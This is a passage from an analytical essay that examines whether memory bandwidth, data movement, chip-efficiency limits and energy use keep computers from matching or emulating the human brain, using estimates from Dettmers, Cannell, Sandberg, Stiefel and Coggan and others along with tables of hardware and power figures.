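Distance also explains why memory slows as it grows. The fastest memory on a chip, SRAM, stores its bits in a flat grid. Quadrupling the number of bits doubles the grid's width, so signals travel twice as far. Processors therefore keep a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and larger, slower ones further away. Dettmers used this example in 2025, noting that the three levels of memory use the same technology and that the larger ones are slower because they are further away.

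### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Data movement became the centre of his argument in the 2025 essay. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but improve the wires much less, so memory now takes up most of a chip's area. He wrote that engineers could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s of arithmetic on one chip, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

The energy figures that Ho and colleagues collected support him. One 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from the chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the operation.

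A chip can avoid this only by using each number many times, as it does when it multiplies large grids of numbers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs grids of about 900 × 900 to keep its arithmetic units from sitting idle while data arrives from memory.

A simulated brain is a bad case, since it uses each synapse's strength once and moves on. Suppose a program stores 10^14 synapses at one byte each and reads all of them every millisecond:

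10^14 bytes × 1,000 readings per second = 10^17 bytes per second.

An H100 can read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so the program needs about 30,000 of them. Nvidia's newer GB300 reads about 8 × 10^12, so the program would need only 12,500. Musk says Colossus 2 has 550,000 chips of that generation, 44 times as many. Even with 10^15 synapses at four bytes each, the site would have just about enough memory bandwidth.

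Most of this reading is unnecessary, because here too the program can skip synapses that have received no spike.

| What the program reads | Bytes per second | H100s needed for the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, every millisecond | 10^17 | 30,000 |
| Synapses that receive a spike, at 1 per second | 10^14 | 30 |
| Synapses that receive a spike, at 0.1 per second | 10^13 | 3 |

To get these savings, a program should store all the synapses that one neuron's spikes reach next to each other in memory. Each spike then triggers one long read instead of a thousand scattered ones. The program must also update the neurons' voltages, and reading and writing 10^11 of them at four bytes each, every millisecond, takes another 8 × 10^14 bytes per second, the memory bandwidth of 240 H100s. With these savings, the size of the memory matters more than its speed, since storing 10^14 bytes takes 1,250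 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

The network may then become the bottleneck. If the program scatters neurons at random over 1,250 chips, each spike may have to reach several hundred of them, and at most 1,000. At four bytes per message and one spike per neuron per second, each chip would send up to 320 gigabytes per second, while a 400-gigabit network card carries 50 gigabytes per second. Using ten times as many chips would reduce the load on each to 32 gigabytes per second. Neurons also connect mostly to their neighbours, so a program that keeps neighbours on the same chip would send far fewer messages between chips.

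In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell calculated how much energy a computer would need to read all the synaptic strengths from memory. Moving 10^15 bits over the 3 centimetres between a chip and its memory takes about 3 kilojoules, so doing this 100 times per second would draw 300 kilowatts. The brain stores each strength at the synapse itself and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, which he estimated to be 10,000 times more efficient.

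He also described a way to fetch less data for each copy of a network. About 1,000 of the GPUs (AI chips) of 2021 could hold a brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it at once, using each number they fetched for all the copies. AI companies already do this when they use one model to answer many users at once. It would help less with emulated people, because each person's synapses are different and keep changing.

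### Distance and the largest useful cluster

Dettmers anticipated the objection that one can simply build more chips. He argued that beyond some size, adding chips reduces a cluster's processing power, because the speed of light is fixed and "networking scales abysmally". In his experience, doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time.

The speed of light is no obstacle to simulating a brain in real time. The brain's fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so they take a millisecond to carry one 10 centimetres. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in that time. A program with one-millisecond steps could therefore run on computers spread over a site a kilometre wide, where a round trip would take about 10 microseconds, or 1% of each step. Network equipment adds further delays, from about 1 microsecond for a single message to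 about 10 for eight linked GPUs to add up their results. Distance would matter for a simulation that ran a thousand times faster than real time, because each step would last a microsecond, in which light covers only 200 metres of fibre.

Training an AI model is harder to spread across many chips, because much of the work has to happen in order. Each layer of the model needs the output of the one before it, and the program has to finish a batch of examples and adjust the model's weights before it starts the next batch. More chips can share a batch, and larger batches help until extra examples hardly improve the adjustment.

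Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a mathematical model of these constraints and calculated how large a three-month training run could be. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, so their totals translate into the following speeds:

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Sustained FLOP/s | What happens at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^21 | With H100s and ordinary networks, chips begin to wait for data |
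| 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^23 | With the fastest links on sale in 2024, delays begin to slow the run |
| 10^31 | 1.3 × 10^24 | The steps that must happen in order fill the whole three months |

Dettmers was right that there is a largest useful cluster, but on this calculation it would sustain about a thousand times the computing power he estimated for the brain. Real clusters will probably do somewhat worse, because the calculation leaves out some overheads. They could do better if larger batches work, or if researchers can make models wider and shallower.

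Extra chips also remain useful when they have to wait for data. In this model, the share of peak speed each chip reaches falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so a thousand times as many chips would still deliver 100 to 180 times the speed. Extra chips stop helping only when delays in the chain of steps limit the speed, and in 2024 that point was still a factor of about 10,000 away.

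The history of AI also shows how much adding chips can increase computation. According to Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*, the computation used to train the largest models grew about 100 million times between 2012 and 2023. The A100, a common training chip at the end of that period, is only about 200 times as fast as the graphics card that researchers used for the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012. Most of the remaining factor of 500,000 came from using more chips for longer.

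### How much better conventional chips can get

Ho and colleagues estimated the most arithmetic that a conventional chip could ever do per joule. They added two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (energy to charge the wires)

The energy estimate for switches starts from the Landauer limit and allows 10 to 100 times more, because a transistor working at the limit would make constant errors. The estimate for wires multiplies length, voltage squared and capacitance per centimetre, which is the charge a centimetre of wire takes up per volt. This capacitance has hardly changed in the past one or two decades, so most of the energy savings would have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages.

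None of these quantities has a known minimum, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range and drew many random combinations. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Since the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement. In their summary, they give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

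This is close to the "two orders of magnitude" that Dettmers thought were left in 2020, so his claim about single chips is well supported. But if all the chips in Colossus 2 worked at that limit, they could reach a peak of about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP/s on the 946 megawatts that the site's hardware can already draw. That is 250 times Dettmers's figure for the brain. Meeting a requirement of 10^25 FLOP/s would take 34 gigawatts.

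Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the same estimate for conventional chips, then discusses what other technologies might add. If an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, the Landauer limit allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, over a million times more than today's chips. No one knows how to build such a chip, and the figure leaves out the energy needed for reliability and wiring, which Ho and colleagues included. The essay, which Forethought calls a rough research note, also estimates that chip production on Earth could grow about 100,000-fold, mainly by capturing more solar energy.

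### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, who works on low-level AI software, answered Dettmers's 2025 essay within about a week. He argued that programmers waste most of the speed that chips already have. *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary by his employer, Together AI, says that leading training runs often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and that chips running a finished model often reach less than 10%. Fu added that the models of 2025 were built on older hardware, so their abilities showed nothing about what clusters of 100,000 or more new chips could do.

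Raising utilisation from 20% to the 40% that Meta achieved doubles the speed of training. A perfect program would reach 100%, which limits the total gain to a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings.

Dettmers's argument also predicts low utilisation. When a model generates text, the chip has to read the weights again for every new token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes a low share of peak FLOPs as natural in this case and suggests measuring the share of memory bandwidth used instead. But some of the waste comes from bad software. The same page reports that programmers made one model run 110 times faster on an unchanged AMD chip in 26 days, a gain that mostly reflects how poorly the first version ran.

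Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, claims more broadly in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, software and chips to suit one another can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. This could help a great deal with a *functional match*, where the aim is to do a task with whatever computation works, but it does little for *equal arithmetic speed* because the chips' peak speed doesn't change. When Fu and Dettmers debated their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dettmers still emphasized the limits of moving data to and from memory, and Fu still emphasized unused capacity.

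### Is the brain itself near the limit?

Dettmers wrote in 2020 that the brain's computation is far denser than any classical computer's will ever be. Cannell claims in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a machine of its size. He estimates that GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limit.

He assumes that sending one bit reliably along a wire requires a minimum amount of energy per nanometre. For all the brain's wiring, this comes to about 1 watt. He also assumes that the larger synapses multiply with 8-bit precision. Doing this with a noisy electrical signal takes about 100,000 charged particles per operation, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts in all, so it seems to waste little.

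This is compatible with the estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. Cannell's 100,000 particles, at 1.6 × 10^-20 joules each, use about 500,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit, but he counts this as unavoidable, whereas Laughlin compares the brain with an ideal machine. The CMOS study reaches a similar number by a different method, with a central estimate for an 8-bit operation about half of Cannell's. Chips at that limit could do roughly 10^17 four-bit operations per second on 20 watts, which is the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain but 10,000 times less than Dettmers's figure.

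Readers attacked the argument about size most directly. Cannell had calculated that a brain ten times smaller with the same power output would heat up to about 1,180 kelvin, using the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation. Critics replied that brains and chips lose heat to a fluid that touches them, and that shorter wires would use less power. Cannell answered that halving the radius cuts the cooling surface to a quarter but the power the wires use only to a half, and the two sides did not settle the matter.

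Others objected that his limits apply only to conventional computers, and that people could use optical or superconducting links or just make more GPUs. He agreed with the first point but thought the alternatives were far off. He also said that Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end GPUs a year, but Colossus 2 alone now has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s.

Cannell argues that there is a limit to how far machines could surpass the brain while using the same amount of power. Even if he is entirely right, this doesn't imply that matching the brain is far off. He wrote that a single GPU from 2021 could already do the arithmetic of a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace and lacked only the memory.

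### Other kinds of chip

Several designs are meant to shorten the path between memory and arithmetic. The simplest is to stack memory in layers. Dettmers wrote in 2020 that three-dimensional memory had only a couple of extra layers, and that so much of it was faulty that it was almost uneconomic. He did not expect this to improve. Yet the GB300 uses stacks of 12 memory layers, and every leading AI chip now has stacked memory. He was more accurate about arithmetic circuits, where heat still makes it hard to stack layers.

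He also predicted a switch to wafer-scale chips, which fill the whole silicon disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. The American company Cerebras sells them, but most AI data centres still use ordinary GPUs. By the company's figures, its WSE-3 reads 2.1 × 10^16 bytes per second from memory on the wafer, more than 6,000 times as fast as an H100. Five wafers could supply the 10^17 bytes per second of the wasteful brain simulation. But each holds only 44 gigabytes, so storing the 10^14 synapses would take about 2,300 wafers.

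Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by placing memory beside each group of artificial neurons and working mainly when spikes arrive. Intel's 2024 machine, Hala Point, holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 of these machines, which together would draw up to 2 megawatts. That is a small load for a data centre but 100,000 times what a brain uses. Intel's neurons are also very simple, so matching the brain's number of neurons would not be enough to emulate it.

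Reversible chips are designed to avoid the energy losses that the CMOS study treats as fixed. An ordinary transistor turns the energy in its stored charge into heat each time it switches. A reversible circuit moves the charge gradually and recovers most of the energy, but must switch more slowly. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) presents this approach as a way past the limits of ordinary chips. So far the approach has produced small test circuits, but no processors that run large AI models.

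Specialised digital chips have a better record. *Limits to computation* reports that they have made simulations of biological molecules 100 times as fast and video decoding 500 times as efficient. Such chips cost a lot to design and often can't adapt to new methods. This inflexibility is a serious drawback for brain emulation while nobody knows which method it needs.

Dettmers made an exception for quantum computers in 2020 because Google's Hartmut Neven had claimed that their power grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the number of doublings itself keeps doubling. Dettmers thought that if the overhead of the constant error correction these machines need also grew exponentially, they would be useful for chemistry but not for AI, and that if it grew more slowly, they could overtake classical computers in 2035. He also worried that nobody could feed them data fast enough. His forecast was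 a guess, and there were no known AI programs for these machines to run.

### The predictions of 2020 and 2025

Nvidia's published figures for four generations of its chips give a test of the claim that GPUs have stopped improving:

| Chip | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | Memory (bytes/s) | FLOP per byte | Power (watts) | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2017 | 0.125 × 10^15 | 0.9 × 10^12 | 139 | 300 | 0.4 × 10^12 |
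| A100, 2020 | 0.31 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 200 | 400 | 0.8 × 10^12 |
| H100, 2022 | 0.99 × 10^15 | 3.35 × 10^12 | 295 | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| GB300, 2025 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^12 | 312 | 1,400 | 1.8 × 10^12 |

The table mostly supports Dettmers. Memory has fallen behind arithmetic in every generation, though only slightly in the latest. The GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but it has two large pieces of silicon instead of one and uses twice the power. The gain per piece of silicon and per joule is only about 26% in three years.

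Prices have also risen with speed. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in August 2023. An A100 is about a third as fast and cost roughly $10,000 to $15,000, so a dollar spent on an H100 bought between 1 and 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a dollar spent on an A100.

Dettmers's date of 2018 for the peak in performance per cost is less convincing. He wrote that later gains came from one-off features: 16-bit numbers, circuits for multiplying matrices, stacked memory, a unit that moves data in bulk, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. But Nvidia was already selling chips with the first three in 2017, the year before that peak. His argument about precision is more convincing. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, and only two halvings remain after 4 bits. He thought that even those would bring trade-offs instead of clear gains.

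Whole machines, however, have already improved more than a hundredfold. In 2020 the supercomputer Summit still had one of the highest 16-bit peaks in the world, at a little over 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A hundredfold increase would have ended at about 3 × 10^20, below Dettmers's estimate for the brain, but Colossus 2 reached about 1.1 × 10^21 within six years.

Training runs have grown by a similar factor. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest run that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph knew of in November 2024 used around 10^26, some 300 times more. A run of 5 × 10^26 would take 2.3 months on 100,000 H100s, according to a calculation in *GPT 5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. On a strict reading, growth has therefore exceeded the limit of two powers of ten. Dettmers did allow one or two more for networks that are easier to spread over many chips, which would put his ceiling for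 a training run between 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27. He also spoke of "capability", which need not grow at the same rate as computation.

In his 2025 essay, Dettmers argued that cost limits progress as well as physics, because each equal step takes a multiple of the resources of the step before. In his account, GPUs improved fast enough for years to offset this growth, but companies must now buy ever more chips. He gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further improvement became physically infeasible, and expected improvements in how chips work together inside a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

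That leaves Dettmers's prediction open until December 2027. The largest sites have kept growing in the ten months since his essay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also expected data movement to start slowing training runs in about 2027, but only on ordinary networks, and they put the absolute barrier around 2031. If Dettmers is right, training runs should stop growing by the end of 2027, even where companies can still pay for the chips and power.

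## The argument from energy use

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The American supercomputer Frontier draws 21 megawatts, about a million times as much, and the computing hardware at the Colossus 2 data centre can draw 946 megawatts. Some sceptics conclude that even if engineers could build enough chips to equal the brain, running them would take more electricity than any country can generate.

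### Where the brain's 20 watts go

The brain uses much of its energy to stay ready to signal. Pumps in each neuron's membrane push sodium out and potassium in, which keeps the inside of the cell at about -60 millivolts relative to the outside. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this voltage lets the neuron respond quickly when a signal arrives. Charge constantly leaks back, so the pumps must keep running whether or not the neuron fires.

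Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, uses the breakdown of energy use from Lennie's study of the cortex. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons takes 28% of the brain's energy, and doing the same for glial cells takes another 10%. Spikes take about 13%, and releasing and recycling the chemicals at synapses takes about 1%. Much of the rest keeps the cells alive. On these figures, signals use less than 3 watts.

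The physicist Karlheinz Meier divided the energy differently. He assumed that 10^11 neurons each fire once per second and use 10^-10 joules per spike, for a total of 10 watts. He also assumed that 10^15 synapses each pass on one signal per second and use 10^-14 joules per signal, for another 10 watts. Sandberg thought Meier's and Lennie's estimates were not far apart, but Meier's gives synapses 50 times as much energy. Chiel and colleagues also list synapses among the largest users. The amount of energy the brain uses for computing, as opposed to upkeep, is therefore uncertain by a factor of about seven.

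### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan doubted that FLOP/s was a sensible measure of a brain's speed. They instead compared the energy a real brain uses with the energy a computer uses to simulate one. Their example was the Blue Brain Project, a now-disbanded Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail.

Blue Brain's computer needed more than eight hours at 270 kilowatts, or 7.8 × 10^9 joules, to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one second of its activity would take 7.8 × 10^13 joules.

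Stiefel and Coggan compared this with a brain, which they estimated uses 12 watts. A computer 10,000 times larger would draw 2.7 gigawatts, which they gave as 9 × 10^8 times the brain's power. It would also run 30,000 times too slowly, so they multiplied the ratio by that factor and concluded that computers use 2.7 × 10^13 times as much energy as a brain. But 2.7 gigawatts is only 2.25 × 10^8 times 12 watts, so the final ratio should be about 7 × 10^12, a quarter of theirs.

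They put the ratio into what they call the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E_brain | Power of one human brain | 12 watts |
| f | How many times more energy a computer uses than a brain | 2.7 × 10^13 |
| G | Number of brains the machine must match | 8 × 10^9 |
| s | How many times better than those brains it must be | 3 |

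The value of G is the world's population, because people achieve far more in groups than alone. The value of s comes from comparing our brains with those of chimpanzees, which are about a third the size, because a superintelligence should exceed people by as much as people exceed chimpanzees.

The product is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about a fiftieth of the sun's total output. If the target is a single brain (G = 1), the product is 9.7 × 10^14 watts. Power stations in the United States could generate 1.2 × 10^12 watts in February 2022, so even the lower figure is about 800 times that capacity.

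These results apply only to present semiconductor technology, and Stiefel and Coggan did not think superintelligence impossible in principle. They expected that a machine built from large organic molecules, using principles from biology, might compute as efficiently as a brain. They had little hope for quantum computers, which were too small, or for optical links, which save energy on moving data but not on arithmetic. Their earlier preprint, *Energetics of artificial intelligence*, was more categorical, calling the energy problem a "hard limit" that "will prevent" superintelligence.

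Their target is also much harder than matching one brain, for which G and s both equal 1. The choice of simulation matters even more. The part of Blue Brain's machine that ran the simulation could perform 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP over eight hours. Scaled to a whole human brain, this is 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each second of activity, about 400 times Dettmers's requirement. The simulation probably left much of this capacity idle, but the equation counts all of it.

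Stiefel and Coggan expected a critic to say that a machine could leave out biological detail. They replied that it must still carry out the same amount of computation, and that even a thousandfold saving would only reduce the problem. By their own figures, though, a thousandfold saving removes most of it:

| Assumptions | Power |
|---|---|
| As published, 8 billion brains and a threefold margin | 7.8 × 10^24 watts |
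| One brain and a threefold margin | 9.7 × 10^14 watts |
| One brain, no margin, division corrected | 8 × 10^13 watts |
| The same, with the thousandfold saving | 8 × 10^10 watts |
| The same, on a computer as efficient as Frontier | 5 × 10^9 watts |

The last row uses a figure from the paper itself. Frontier performs 8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule, about 15 times as many as Blue Brain's machine. If a simulation could use both machines equally well, one brain would need 5 gigawatts, less than half a percent of American generating capacity. That is still an enormous amount of power for one brain, but several large power stations could supply it.

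In 2026, Chiel and colleagues, including Coggan, repeated the claim that mimicking a human brain would take far more energy than the United States produces. They did not recalculate the figure for newer hardware. They used it to argue for research into more efficient chips and programs that borrow from neurobiology.

### Simulating a person, or evolving one

In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield started from the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. He estimated that simulating a robot with a network of this size takes about 9 joules per hour, some 2,000 times what a real animal as small as the worm uses. For a network as complex as a human brain, he multiplied by 10^10 to 10^12, then raised the figure further because complex creatures need longer tests. He estimated that simulating and testing one artificial human would take 10^17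 joules.

He didn't say how long the test would last. If it lasted 20 years, roughly as long as a person takes to grow up, it would draw about 160 megawatts, a sixth of what the hardware at Colossus 2 can draw.

His much larger figure is for evolving such a machine, by simulating a population, keeping the best individuals and repeating:

energy = generations × population × energy per individual

Winfield multiplied the energy estimate by a million to account for generations, population, other species that evolve alongside, and failed attempts. He called this factor very optimistic. The total is 10^23 joules, or about 200 years of all human energy use at the 2010 rate.

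This is a good argument against copying evolution by brute force, but Winfield himself listed two other routes, designing the machine and reverse-engineering the brain. AI companies train one network at a time instead of breeding millions. In a 2.3-month training run on 100,000 H100s, the chips use about 4 × 10^14 joules, less than 1/200 of the energy he allowed for testing one individual. Such runs haven't produced an artificial human, so the comparison only shows that his million-fold factor doesn't apply to every method.

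Winfield also compared the energy a person and a machine used on the same task. In a two-hour match in 2016, the Go champion Lee Sedol burned about 170 kilocalories, and by Winfield's account DeepMind's program AlphaGo used 50,000 times as much energy to beat him. A year later DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, running on a single machine with four AI chips, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to nil. The energy used by the first machine to do a task can be a poor guide to how much the task needs.

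### Power needed for each requirement

For any requirement, the power a computer needs is

power = requirement / operations per joule

with the requirement in FLOP/s. Colossus 2 gives a reasonable value for the hardware of 2026. A peak of 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 946 megawatts is 1.2 × 10^12 operations per joule. At the 40% of peak that Meta achieved in training, it is 4.6 × 10^11.

Programs that keep waiting for data perform far fewer operations per joule. On HPCG, El Capitan performs 17.4 petaFLOP/s while drawing about 30 megawatts, or 5.8 × 10^8 operations per joule. This is about 800 times lower, partly because HPCG uses 64-bit numbers. The last column of the table makes a more optimistic assumption, that chips run at full speed and reach the limit Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional technology.

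| Requirement (FLOP/s) | AI hardware at 40% of peak | About as much as | HPCG on El Capitan | Conventional chips at their limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2.2 kilowatts | An electric kettle | 1.7 megawatts | 3.4 watts |
| 10^18 | 2.2 megawatts | A small data centre | 1.7 gigawatts | 3.4 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | 2.2 gigawatts | Two large nuclear reactors | 1.7 terawatts | 3.4 megawatts |

Meeting Dettmers's requirement on AI hardware would take a little more than twice the power of Colossus 2. Only the bottom entry in the HPCG column exceeds the generating capacity of the United States. The claim about national power supplies therefore holds only if the requirement is very high and the program uses its chips inefficiently, which is a fair description of a detailed brain emulation on today's supercomputers.

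Conventional chips at their limit could perform about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, the power the brain uses. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a machine could therefore do it on the same power. If it takes 10^18, the machine would draw about 170 times as much power as a brain, and if it takes 10^21, about 170,000 times as much. In either of those cases, matching the brain on 20 watts would require a different technology.

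### What real simulations use

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used Japan's K computer to simulate a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) reports that simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, and puts the network at 1% of the brain's. K drew about 12.7 megawatts when running the LINPACK benchmark. If it drew as much during the simulation, it used 3 × 10^10 joules to simulate one second of activity. At that rate, simulating a whole brain in real time would take a hundred times as much energy every second, or 3 terawatts.

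The K supercomputer performed 10.5 petaFLOP/s on LINPACK, according to Dice Insights' *Supercomputer Launches World's Largest Neuronal Network Simulation* (2013), or about 8 × 10^8 operations per joule. At that efficiency, even a requirement of 10^18 FLOP/s should take only 1.2 gigawatts. Scaling up K's actual neuronal simulation to a whole brain in real time gives a power requirement about 2,500 times as high.

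A more recent simulation helps to explain the difference. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a network with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. The program sustained 24.4 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' peak. Messages about spikes averaged 357 bytes, but the network links come near full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. The processors also lose time fetching synapses from memory, and they keep drawing power while they wait.

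K's run had further handicaps, because its chips were old by today's standards and the program reserved 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons so that the synapses could change, as they do in learning. The team was testing how large a network the machine could handle, not trying to save energy. Markus Diesmann, who led the team, predicted that exascale computers would be able to simulate the whole brain at the level of neurons and synapses. Feng and colleagues have now simulated a network with as many neurons and synapses as the brain, but the neurons are very simple and the synapses never change, so the network cannot learn.

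They also tested regenerating synapses from random numbers whenever a spike arrives, instead of storing them, which cut memory use to about a fifth. This works because their synapses are random to begin with. A particular person's synapses depend on what that person has learned, and no short formula reproduces them.

Smaller simulations show how much energy better engineering can save. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compared measurements from many groups that had simulated the same model of the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. The groups measured the energy used per synaptic event, which is one spike arriving at one synapse. The table scales some of their results up to a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 such events per second, or one per second at each synapse.

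| System | Year | Microjoules per synaptic event | Power for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve server nodes | 2018 | 9.9 | 1 to 10 gigawatts |
| One GPU | 2018 | 0.47 | 47 to 470 megawatts |
| One GPU | 2023 | 0.074 | 7 to 74 megawatts |
| neuroAIx, 35 reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 0.048 | 5 to 48 megawatts |

The energy per event fell about 200-fold in five years, though the most efficient system of 2018 already used only a twentieth as much as the server nodes. NeuroAIx is ten times more efficient than that system, which means efficiency doubled every year and a half. Software changes alone cut the energy use of SpiNNaker, a British computer designed for such networks, from 4.4 microjoules per event to 0.6 in one year.

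The scaled-up figures leave out the energy needed to link more than a hundred thousand of these patches into one brain, and that energy could be large. If each synapse received one spike per second, K used about 3,000 microjoules per event. A brain uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules per event (a femtojoule is a billionth of a microjoule), so even neuroAIx uses at least 60,000 times as much.

Senk and colleagues expect that future chips could reach about 0.01 microjoules. BrainScaleS, a German system that gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, already comes close on a smaller version of the network. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that programs which compute only when spikes arrive could cut the computation by a few powers of ten, but most of the software tools for writing them are missing. The report concludes that real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible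 fairly soon, at least initially on large clusters.

### Sandberg's reply to Krauss

Sandberg's report responds to the figure of 10 terawatts that Krauss gave in *What, Me Worry?* (2015). Krauss didn't explain the figure, so Sandberg worked out how much computation it implied. He estimated that the average computer uses 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is more than most estimates for the brain.

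The figure of 25 nanojoules looks like a mistake. Sandberg calculated it from 2.5 terawatts for all the world's computers, but in a companion post to the blog version, *Energetics of the brain and AI*, he wrote that computing used about 1 petawatt-hour a year out of more than 22 generated. Twenty-two petawatt-hours a year is an average of 2.5 terawatts, so he seems to have attributed all the world's electricity to computers. Counting only the electricity computers used gives about 1.1 nanojoules per operation. Krauss's 10 terawatts would then power 9 × 10^21 operations per second, which makes his implied requirement even more extreme.

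Sandberg also pointed out that GPUs could already transcribe speech fairly well. A 100-watt GPU uses 10^-11 of Krauss's 10 terawatts, and transcribing speech is surely more than 10^-11 of what a brain does.

He also objected, more generally, that people can get any energy figure they like by choosing how many operations to assume the brain performs. The brain's estimated efficiency depends on the same choice. If each synapse does the work of a Hodgkin-Huxley model, which takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, the brain is close to maximum efficiency. By Sandberg's calculation, the Landauer limit allows only about 17 times as many operations on the brain's 20 watts. If all that matters is whether each neuron fires, the brain is far less efficient. In one simple model, a neuron loses about one bit of information per spike, or 10^11 bits per second for the whole brain. Erasing that many bits requires less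 than a billionth of a watt, so the brain uses tens of billions of times more energy than it must.

For AI, Sandberg thought it was a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for a task. A simpler model of a neuron can cut energy use by a factor of about 100, and specialised chips can cut it by another 10 to 100. The method used matters even more. Sandberg estimated that a person takes an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer takes microseconds. The brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. Even if a 150-watt processor took 100 microseconds, it would use 0.015 joules, about five million times less. People are very bad at sorting, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that the brain's energy advantage depends on the task.

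### The trend in operations per joule

Krauss put the doubling time of computing per watt at three years, but Sandberg put it at 1.57 years, following the trend known as Koomey's law. At that rate, Krauss's 40 doublings would take 63 years instead of 120 and end in 2078.

Later chips support Sandberg less than they first appear to. He cited the Titan X, a 2015 GPU that performed 6.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 250 watts. The GB300, ten years later, performs 72 times as many operations per joule, which is one doubling every 1.6 years. But the Titan X figure is for 32-bit numbers, and much of the gain came from one-off features that the V100 already had in 2017. From the V100 to the GB300, efficiency rose only 4.3-fold in eight years, or one doubling every 3.8 years, which is slower than Krauss assumed.

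The estimated limit for conventional chips leaves room for seven or eight more doublings, not 40. Krauss similarly wrote that 40 doublings were extremely unlikely "without essentially changing the way computers compute." On present evidence he was right. He saw no other obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine.

### Cost, copies and robots

A machine that uses a lot of power is expensive to run, but it can still be built. The next table gives the cost of running one brain-equivalent for an hour, assuming electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and H100s that cost $30,000, last four years and run at 40% of their peak.

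| Requirement (FLOP/s) | Electricity per hour | Chips per hour | Brain-equivalents on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $0.17 | $2.20 | 440,000 |
| 10^18 | $170 | $2,200 | 440 |
| 10^21 | $170,000 | $2.2 million | 0.44 |

The chips cost about 13 times as much as the electricity, so they would become unaffordable well before the electricity did. At 10^15 the machine costs less than almost any employee in a rich country. At 10^18 it would be worth running only for very valuable work, and at 10^21 perhaps only as an experiment.

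Energy matters more when many copies are run. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, eight billion brain-equivalents would draw about 17 terawatts, as much as humanity's entire energy use in 2010, while eight billion real brains use 0.16 terawatts. Stiefel and Coggan describe this case with G = 8 × 10^9, and their conclusion about it holds on present hardware even with this low estimate of the computation each brain-equivalent needs. At 10^18 FLOP/s each, the whole generating capacity of the United States would power only about 550,000 copies.

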